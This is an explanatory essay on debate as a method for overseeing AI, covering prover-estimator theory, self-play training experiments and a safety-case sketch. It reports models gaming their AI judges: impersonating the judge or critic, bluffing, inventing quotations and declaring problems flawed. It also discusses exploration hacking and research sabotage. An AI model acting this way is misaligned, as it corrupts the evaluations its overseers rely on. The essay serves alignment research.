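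This version requires that small errors in the human answers don't change the conclusion much. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K × δ. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can raise that rate by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so the method saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, or about 32 for a 1,000-step argument. An argument that needs all 1,000 steps to hold far exceeds that limit. If each step goes from certain to 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them hold falls from 100% to 37%, so K is more than 600.

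The number of human answers needed is fixed, but it can still be large. With the constants in the published procedure and K = 1, settling a single objection takes about 20 million answers. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, though they say they did it mainly to learn Lean.

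The main drawback is length. For a large change to a program, the coder would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Debate was appealing in 2018 because nobody had to write out the whole tree of arguments. The trained system also takes more compute to run. In the 2018 proposal it can answer alone, but here a second model still has to read its output, and users trust the answer only if that model raises no objection.

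### Betting on the steps

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, only estimates how likely each part is to be true.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is "yes".
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims that together decide it.
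3. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities settles the subclaims for the moment, and combining them gives an outcome for the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. Alice wins or loses points depending on how this compares with Bob's earlier probability.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

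In each round Alice receives

ρ⁻ᵏ × s × (outcome − p)

and Bob receives the negative of that. Here p is Bob's earlier probability, s is +1 if Alice said it was too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right, and k is the number of rounds still to come. The number ρ, defined below, makes the stakes grow towards the end. Alice also gets a small payment at the start if her answer agrees with a draw from Bob's first estimate.

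Suppose Alice splits the argument with one bad step into all 1,000 steps at once. Bob says that the conclusion is false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives every step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice picks a step and says 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if it is false, which averages to 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0. Saying the number is too high also gains her nothing on average. As long as she doesn't know where the flaw is, she can't benefit from hiding it, and she gets the opening reward only as often as her answer agrees with Bob's estimate.

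Under the theorem, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim herself and has a "stable" argument (defined below) can expect at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ points in a debate of depth d, whatever Bob does. If only a fraction P of her opening answers are right, a suitable Bob can hold her average score to at most P/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small tolerance η. Alice therefore scores highest by answering correctly. If she commits to a strategy first and Bob responds as well as he can, she answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly at equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this order in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

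Bob needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows with q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That expression is 128 for two subclaims and about 10 billion for ten, so my example with 1,000 subclaims only illustrates the arithmetic. A real debate would have to split the claim into a few parts at a time. Halving η also quadruples the computing power Bob needs.

A more serious limitation is that the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists, not that ordinary training would find him. It constructs Bob with an algorithm that nobody could run, because each step uses the true answers to the questions.

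### How much error an argument can absorb

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. If ρ is low, many subclaims can each have a small chance of being wrong without making the conclusion much less reliable.

Suppose that a drug counts as effective if most of 60 studies support it, and 40 do. To overturn this conclusion, at least 10 of the 40 have to be wrong. If someone picks 10 at random to be wrong, each of the 40 has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to lose its majority. The conclusion is therefore four times as likely to fail as any one of those studies, so ρ is 4. The same reasoning gives very different values of ρ for arguments with smaller margins.

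| Argument | Least that must be wrong | Chance that any given part is wrong | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 60 studies support the claim | 10 of the 40 | 1 in 4 | 4 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 1 in 50 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps have to hold | 1 of the 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |

Stability protects an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. Suppose her argument is unstable, all 1,000 of its steps are correct, and Bob wrongly claims that the conclusion is false. He can again give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.001, so Alice wins almost nothing by betting against it. His estimates are the same as an honest Bob would give for an obfuscated argument. He can't do this with the drug studies, because to deny the majority he has to give at least some of the 40 studies a 25% chance of being wrong, and Alice can win much more by betting against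 those estimates.

Prover-estimator debate rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. An honest Bob can beat a lying Alice without stability, but an honest Alice can't win without it, so she needs spare evidence. For instance, a programmer would have to supply enough tests that the code very probably works even if Bob doubts each one a little.

The first version of the theorem was wrong. It defined stability using the probability of one subclaim given the answers to others. Three researchers who then joined as co-authors found the mistake and redefined stability using the unconditional probability of each subclaim. The July 2026 version contains the corrected proof.

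### Challenging steps at random

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen simplified the game in another paper from 2026, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. They noticed that ρ is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already knew, and that Bob can use it to decide how to pick a subclaim at random.

1. Alice answers the question, splits the claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. Her answers have to add up to the conclusion she is defending.
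2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If its ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with higher odds for those that matter more, and the debate continues with that one.
4. At the bottom a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

If Alice lies about the drug studies, at least 10 of the 40 she counts as favourable must be lies. Bob can pick one of the 40 at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a lie, even if he knows nothing about the studies. In general, his chance is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels of splitting, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a false answer 95% of the time. If each split has 60 parts, checking everything would mean judging 216,000 claims.

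The guarantee is also stronger than the 2025 one. It holds for each question, not only on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so Bob no longer has to adapt to the particular Alice he faces. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* argues that this kind of equilibrium is easier to reach in training.

The paper's other main result is a limit on all protocols of this kind. If Bob and the judge can learn what a person would say only by asking, they need about ρᵈ questions between them to tell a true answer from a false one. For a single chain of 1,000 steps, keeping the error rate at 5% takes at least 900 questions. Bob can manage that by doing most of the checking with his own predictions and bringing one step to the judge, as in the 2023 scheme, but he could not check a chain of 10³⁰⁰ steps. Within this model, a dishonest debater can therefore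 hide a flaw in a long enough argument if a single error would overturn it. No change to the rules prevents this, so the judge's only protection is to refuse such arguments.

This refusal can also rule out arguments for true claims. A claim that 50 of 99 papers support may be true, but Alice loses if she defends it that way and the limit on ρ is 4. Correct mathematical proofs have the same problem because they depend on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean, where a computer checks each step, and use debate for conclusions that rest on a body of uncertain evidence. To go further, researchers would have to drop the assumption that human judgement is a black box, or find a way for Bob to exploit the limits of Alice's computing power.

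### Doing without a second debater

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two models of equal ability, incentives that make them really argue, and one side that tells the truth. They ask when a single prover can convince a judge who has access to human judgement. A result they cite shows that a single prover can't do this in general, because when a conclusion depends on every one of many unpredictable answers, the judge has to check all of them.

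One exception is a "robust" computation, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Alice carries out the task and records every question for human judgement together with the answer she claims.
2. She sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the record, which stops her from changing it later.
3. She proves with established cryptographic methods that her conclusion follows from the record.
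4. The judge picks a few entries and puts those questions to a person.

The conclusion can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, so the judge needs only about 1/ε random checks. For the drug studies, at least 10 of the 60 entries would have to be wrong, and a judge making 17 checks would find one of them 95% of the time. A judge who concentrates on the 40 favourable studies, as Bob does, would need 11 checks for the same chance. This is one reason the sensitivity condition covers more cases than robustness does.

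The other exception is a source whose answers follow a rigid mathematical form, a polynomial of low degree. Researchers can convert a database into this form, and the judge then needs only one query. But no such formula is known for human judgement.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against careless raters, but it doesn't make a long chain robust. If eleven people judge each of 1,000 steps, changing the majority on one step takes 6 of 11,000 answers, a smaller fraction than the 1 in 1,000 needed with one judge per step. Alice would have to restructure the argument so that no single step decides it, as in prover-estimator debate.

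### From theorems to language models

These four papers contain proofs but no experiments with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the central empirical question is how to turn their rules into training experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes the experiments by Michael, Kenton, Khan and their colleagues as inspired by the theory, but the debaters in those experiments mostly wrote free text, and nobody computed how sensitive an argument was. Elasky and colleagues' comparison, in which one model defends its own solution and another criticises it, is perhaps the closest in form to the theory. This division of labour matches the theory's recommendation, but their critic gave objections instead of probabilities. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also mentions large-scale training for mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

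The documented cases of obfuscation come from human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite the physics debates as evidence that it can arise without anyone planning it. When researchers read debates between models, they mostly found other failures, such as missed passages in the hidden stories and sound objections that the judge ignored in the logic puzzles. These debates lasted a few rounds and were about short texts and problems, which left little room for an argument too large to search. The debaters had also never been trained to win, so they were unlikely to discover obfuscation. Its scarcity in these debates is therefore weak evidence about stronger models.

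Two requirements make the theory hard to apply to ordinary language. The first is an agreed rule for combining subclaims. If the rule is that a claim holds when most studies support it, ρ can be calculated. But nobody can write down exactly how a job applicant's experience, references and résumé gap should combine to decide whether she gets an interview, so nobody can calculate ρ for that question. Debaters would have to argue about the rule itself. The OpenAI team allowed for this by letting them debate whether a set of true claims really supported the conclusion, but the later theorems assume the rule is already agreed.

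The second is a judge whose answers at the bottom of the tree are reliable. The 2023 paper allows for raters who disagree with each other, but leaves open what happens if they are consistently wrong about some questions. The 2025 paper lists these systematic errors as a problem still to be solved, and also the possibility that debaters hide information in their choice of subclaims. Deeper trees also make lies harder to catch. At ρ = 4, Bob has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie after three levels of splitting, but less than one in a million after ten.

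I would therefore treat the theory as a guide to designing debates, not yet as a description of the debates language models have had. It suggests specific things for experimenters to try, such as rewarding arguments that have more evidence than they need and asking the critic for probabilities. It also provides a candidate for the protocol needed in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched in 2025.

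None of the repairs works for knowledge that people or models can't break into steps. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% sure of far more things than they could prove to a layperson at that level of confidence, even with a long written argument. An expert's concepts may be compact and well tested, but the reason to trust them may be years of experience. A model trained on a lot of data could likewise produce a correct, well-founded answer but have no argument for it that either side could check.

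## Does training models to win debates make them honest?

Irving and colleagues expected self-play to make debaters honest, because lying no longer helps a debater win once its opponent can expose any lie. They also worried that honest players might lose the ability to expose lies, and that rewarding a model for being convincing might teach it to deceive.

Most experiments with language models couldn't test the hope or the worries, because winning a debate didn't change the models. Researchers told a model which answer to defend or, like Khan and colleagues, submitted the most persuasive of its drafts. When a model is trained to win, an argument that fools the judge once becomes more likely in every later debate.

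### Practising both sides

A researcher at Anthropic trained debaters built on Claude 2, the company's language model at the time, and described the results in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debaters argued over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, and the judge could not see the stories. In earlier multi-round debates at Anthropic, debaters had failed to engage with their opponents, so each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The same model wrote both arguments, one for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong one.

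The judge, also built on Claude 2, scored each answer, and an argument's reward was the score of the answer it supported minus the score of the other answer. If the judge rates one answer nine times as likely as the other, the scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, so the argument for the likelier answer gets 2.2 and the other gets −2.2. The researcher also trained the judge, giving it the correct answers to training questions so that it could learn to pick the right one after reading both arguments. A "blind" judge had the same training without the arguments. The table gives both judges' accuracy on 500 new questions.

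| Training step | Judge who reads both arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% comes from training the judge. Each figure pools debaters from different stages of training, so the table doesn't show whether better debaters make the judge more accurate. The debaters got better at winning, and when the researcher read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, the model seemed to be learning to find better evidence. But the judge's accuracy showed no strong trend with the debaters' strength, and it was much lower when the debater with the right answer was weaker than its opponent.

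Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to report a gain from training the debaters. They also used QuALITY. Their debater was an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. Its only advantage over its much more capable judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was that it could read the story.

The researchers trained the judge first. GPT-4-Turbo had agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. They trained it to imitate people's verdicts on earlier debates and consultancies, much as Irving and colleagues had proposed in 2018, and then left it alone. They trained the debater in four steps:

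1. The model learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. It then debated a copy of itself. On each turn of the player in training, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. The judge's final confidence in the player's answer, averaged over the continuations, gave each speech a score between 0 and 1.
4. The model learned to prefer the higher-scoring speech of each pair.

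The last step is a variant of direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. The standard method uses only the information that one output is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the two speeches score r₁ and r₂, the model should prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, that is 80%. For 0.62 and 0.60, it is only 53%, so the model learns little from two speeches with similar scores.

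By the end, the debater won 67% of its debates against versions of itself from other points in training, up from 31% for the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when the trained model debated a copy of itself than when the earlier version did. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants in the same way. The judge accepted their answers 36% of the time at first and about 50% at the end, but became no more accurate.

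The two kinds of training also produced different habits. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop is barely significant. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of what it quoted repeated its first. The researchers also tested the same models with GPT-4o as the judge, without training it to judge. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). Some of what the consultants learned apparently worked only on the judge they had trained against.

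Arnesen and colleagues also used three forms of consultancy to test which part of debate helps the judge. The figures are averages over models from all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the gain comes from hearing a case for both answers, and letting the debaters reply to each other adds at most two points. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The trained debaters did write what looked like refutations. For example, in a debate about why a family in a story was travelling, each accused the other of misreading a quotation. But Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that such exchanges changed the verdict.

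Neither experiment could show a model becoming honest, because both assigned the model an answer to defend, and half of the training rewarded it for defending a wrong answer well. The experiments test whether practice on both sides helps the judge find the truth, which it did slightly in 2024 and not clearly in 2023. They provide little evidence on whether self-play finds an equilibrium and stays there (claim 3). Arnesen and colleagues ran only two rounds of training and saw signs that more would help further. The experiments also don't test whether debaters lose no ability (claim 4), because neither measured how well the trained models could answer questions themselves.

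### A model that picks its own answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, stopped assigning answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward in place of a person. Reward hacking means that the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward goes up while its work gets worse. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used mathematics problems similar to those of a demanding American school competition. Each game went as follows:

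1. The answerer reads the problem, reasons privately and writes out a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution and writes a critique. It can't see the answerer's private reasoning.
3. A weaker model, the judge, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is right. It does this eight times.
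4. The answerer's reward is the share of the eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six verdicts favour the answerer, it gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The players used a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The answerer started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

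For comparison, they trained the same model without a critic, so that the judge saw only the solution. This baseline's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The answerer learned to declare problems flawed, use an authoritative tone, and insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

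Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge was coping with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, its MCC is 0.63. If the answerer then learns to write more impressively, and the judge approves 68 right solutions and 25 wrong ones, the answerer's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.93, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.25.

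With a critic, the MCC stayed steady for much longer, and the answerer kept its best accuracy. The third row of the table gives a practical ceiling, which the researchers found by replacing the judge with a program that compared each final answer with the correct one.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Program that knows the correct answer | 77.3% |

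Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, or 2.1 points out of 4.7. The gain is small, but the table overstates how accurate the baseline would be in use, because it reports the baseline at its peak. Finding that peak requires the correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant for. Without them, developers would probably train past the peak, and the baseline would get worse.

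These results give claim 4 some support. The model trained with a critic solved more problems than the one trained without, so debate did not make it less capable, although it remained 2.6 points short of a model trained on correct answers. Debate did require more computation. Half of each training batch went to the critic, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, so the answerer took longer to reach its best performance. One model playing both roles may also learn each role less well.

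### A limit on the critic's words

The results depend on a limit on critique length, which the 2018 paper didn't have in this form. In early runs, critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to accept longer texts. Kenton and colleagues then limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized every word over the limit. They conclude that, with current models, debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default unless something restrains the players.

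A critic limited to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. With a 150-word limit, however, the critic began to use bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, although the answerer's accuracy held up.

The judge's task was also harder than it needed to be, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, whatever the reasoning. An answer can be right even if the critic correctly points out a bad step, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In the theory, a judge only has to check the disputed step.

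A parallel study of mathematics debates by Wells and colleagues (2026) was less encouraging. According to Kenton and colleagues, the answerer became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. They suspect that the starting model was already too good at the study's easier problems, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its private reasoning.

### Did the players settle?

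A stable win rate doesn't prove that self-play has settled, because both players could be changing at the same pace. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model throughout training and played each one against its contemporary and against opponents saved 5% of the training run earlier and later. Critics improved for about the first 25% of training. Later answerers beat the same critic more often until about 40% of the way through. After that, neither player showed consistent progress, and the researchers saw no clear cycles.

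This is encouraging for claim 3, but it is a mild test of the worry that critics will forget how to criticise once there is nothing left to criticise. Even at the model's best, about a quarter of the answers were wrong, so the critic always had mistakes to practise on. Opponents saved so close together might also fail to reveal a slow cycle.

Models can also settle without playing as well as possible. The researchers suspected that the critic could do better, so they trained it separately on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when its task was to persuade the judge of the true verdict. So a model that can recognise an error may still be unable to convince a weaker judge of it. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge, which may be stubborn or too inconsistent to learn from.

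### What the critic learned

In some runs, the critic was instructed to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and objecting only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved the same way as a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether "numbers" meant real or complex ones.

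The reward explains why. If the solution is right and the critic admits it, all eight verdicts will probably go to the answerer and the critic gets nothing. A quibble that wins one of the eight earns the critic 0.125. Honest agreement is therefore never the critic's best move under these rules, even if the answerer does best by giving honest solutions. Letting the players agree on a draw is an obvious fix, but preliminary runs with draws did no better than the baseline.

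When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic got worse. It mostly bluffed, and the judge often accepted its claims. The critic invented quotations, falsely claimed that the answerer had misread the problem, and used capital letters for emphasis.

Even so, debate helped this judge, and a third turn in which the answerer replied to the critique helped it more. The reply brought the answerer's accuracy close to what it reached with the normal judge, where the extra turn made no difference. But the answerer's replies, like the critiques, were full of capitals and accusations, so the answers improved without the players learning to argue honestly.

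The researchers also began training with the answerer instructed to give wrong answers. At first it did, sometimes revealing the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". It soon learned to ignore the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer, and it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This happened both in debate and in the baseline with the normal judge, so much of the improvement came from the reward rather than the critic.

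A critic that the researchers instructed to mislead was harder to make honest. With the weak judge, it kept inventing arithmetic errors until the end of training, although the answerer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call such instructions a mild stress test. A model that has learned to deceive through its own training might be much harder to correct than one that was only prompted to deceive.

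Training models to win debates can therefore push them towards right answers when they are free to choose which answer to defend and the judge can usually recognise the right one, but it has not yet produced a critic that tells the truth when lying would win the debate.

### From winning to safe use

Even if better rules fixed the critic and debaters could win only by being right, a developer would still have to show that the resulting system is safe to deploy. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

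The argument concerns a system that does AI research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages that research, for example by faking results. One copy of the system advises researchers but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours on a task that would take a person a week or two, and it returns something like a research paper. The researchers then reset the data centre. "Honest" here means only that the system gives correct answers. The argument has four premises.

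The first is that training has made the system good at the debate game, meaning that it has reached an approximate equilibrium of the whole game. Buhl and colleagues split this into three parts. There must be a pair of good enough players that needs only a feasible amount of computing power, which a mathematical proof could establish. Training must have stopped improving the players, which developers can observe. And the point where it stopped must be the equilibrium that the theory describes, not a lesser one where the players are stuck.

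Exploration hacking is the main threat to the last part, because a deceptive system could avoid the counterarguments that would expose it. Training would then appear to have settled. Developers would need evidence that the players aren't passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees. They suggest several ways to look for it. One is to freeze the first player and continue training its opponent. If the first player's reward barely falls, it probably wasn't holding back. Another is to have a trusted model write many drafts and estimate from the best of them how much more reward was available. Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap.

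The second premise is that a system at equilibrium is mostly correct, with an error rate of at most ε′. Nobody can check this directly, so the sketch compares debate with a process called M, which would take far too much computation to run. M writes out every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated person judge every branch. The argument requires that debate give nearly the same answers as M and that M's answers be right.

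Both halves can fail. An obfuscated argument would lead a debate, but not M, to the wrong answer, and Buhl and colleagues rely on prover-estimator debate to prevent this. M itself could be wrong about conclusions that rest on experience, such as a researcher's sense of which project will work. It could also be wrong if a term changes meaning between branches, because each simulated judge sees only one branch. Cross-examination would catch such changes, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it. M must also be stable against small errors in the judges' answers, and Buhl and colleagues leave a blank where the evidence for this should go.

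The third premise is that the system stays honest in deployment. A system that was honest in training could change when it meets different tasks, or it could have behaved well only because it was being trained. In the sketch, the developers submit every answer and action to debate during deployment and update the model at regular intervals with the same reward, so the system has the same incentive to be right as it had in training. The premise depends on the developers continuing this process and on the system being unable to stop it.

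The fourth premise is that the remaining errors can't together cause a disaster. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system makes its errors where they do the most harm, but argue that sabotaging a research project requires more bad actions than the error rate allows. If an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% are bad on average, it averages at most 10 bad actions, so sabotage that requires 50 appears impossible. A separate copy of the model also checks the final paper, and the researchers use the paper only if it passes all of several debates.

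However, an agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth also has an average error rate of 1%. Buhl and colleagues require that runs can't coordinate with each other, and they warn that copies of one model might do so without communicating. But an agent that misbehaves at random in one run out of a hundred doesn't need to coordinate. To be convincing, this premise would have to limit how errors cluster within runs as well as how many there are.

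The setting must also be one where single mistakes are cheap. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total damage that grows in proportion to

ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the most damage one decision can do, k is the number of decisions between updates, and T is the total number of decisions. If T becomes 100 times larger, the first part grows only tenfold but the second grows a hundredfold. With an ε′ of one in a thousand and a million decisions, the second part alone equals the damage of 1,000 worst-case decisions. That might be tolerable if the damage is flawed research papers, but not if a single action could cause a catastrophe.

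### The premise most likely to fail

Buhl and colleagues worry most openly about exploration, but they also expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. The second premise requires judges' mistakes to be mostly random, because systematic mistakes, unlike random ones, don't average out in training. The training experiments suggest that this requirement is the argument's weakest point.

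An exploration guarantee would show that the players have found the most rewarding strategies available. If the judge has a weakness, those strategies include the ones that exploit it, so the better the first premise holds, the more the argument depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues accept that more exploration doesn't necessarily help when the reward is bad. In the experiment of Kenton and colleagues, the critic quickly learned to exploit the judge's trust in long texts. The remedy was a word limit that kept the critic from using this strategy, which is close to the opposite of an exploration guarantee.

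The sketch has some protection that the experiment lacked. In prover-estimator debate, people judge only small claims at the bottom of the argument, which should be easier than judging an entire solution to a competition problem. The sketch also excludes questions about values, where emotional and moral biases would matter most. The judge in the experiment was a small language model, and people may favor long texts less than it did.

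Nobody has trained debaters against human judges for long enough to learn people's weaknesses. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring human judgement on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, but they admit that good results there may not carry over to other questions. They also don't know how small the systematic error has to be. In their plan a model simulates most of the human verdicts, which adds another source of error, and a capable simulator might misrepresent people deliberately.

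### Irving and Yudkowsky

Irving, who co-wrote the 2025 sketch, is now chief scientist at a new organisation, Resolution. At the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, he debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. gustaf (2026) published an edited record of the exchange in *Transcript*.

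Yudkowsky and Irving began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and each held a hand low or high to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky's first belief was about superalignment, the problem of getting AI systems that are much more capable than people to do what people want. He expects it to be "kind of beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

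Yudkowsky's statement is about institutions and would apply even if all the theorems about debate were correct. The 2025 sketch relies on institutions because the company has to keep the data centre isolated, reset it after every run and continue the training during use. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that the company commit to regular checks by outsiders. The sketch assumes that the system is not extremely superhuman, so it leaves out the systems for which superalignment is hardest.

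Buhl and colleagues don't claim that present methods are enough either. They hope that gradual improvements can close the gaps, and that early systems, used in low-stakes settings, could help with the research needed for more dangerous systems. Under this plan, the first real test of debate would be on systems that are already doing alignment research.

The training experiments partly support both sides. A weaker model kept a stronger one accurate through a long training run, which is the kind of progress Irving's approach needs. But the researchers had to notice that the critic was cheating and find a rule to stop it, and they had the correct answers to check against. On questions nobody can answer, it would be hard to tell whether a critic that wins almost every debate is cheating or right.
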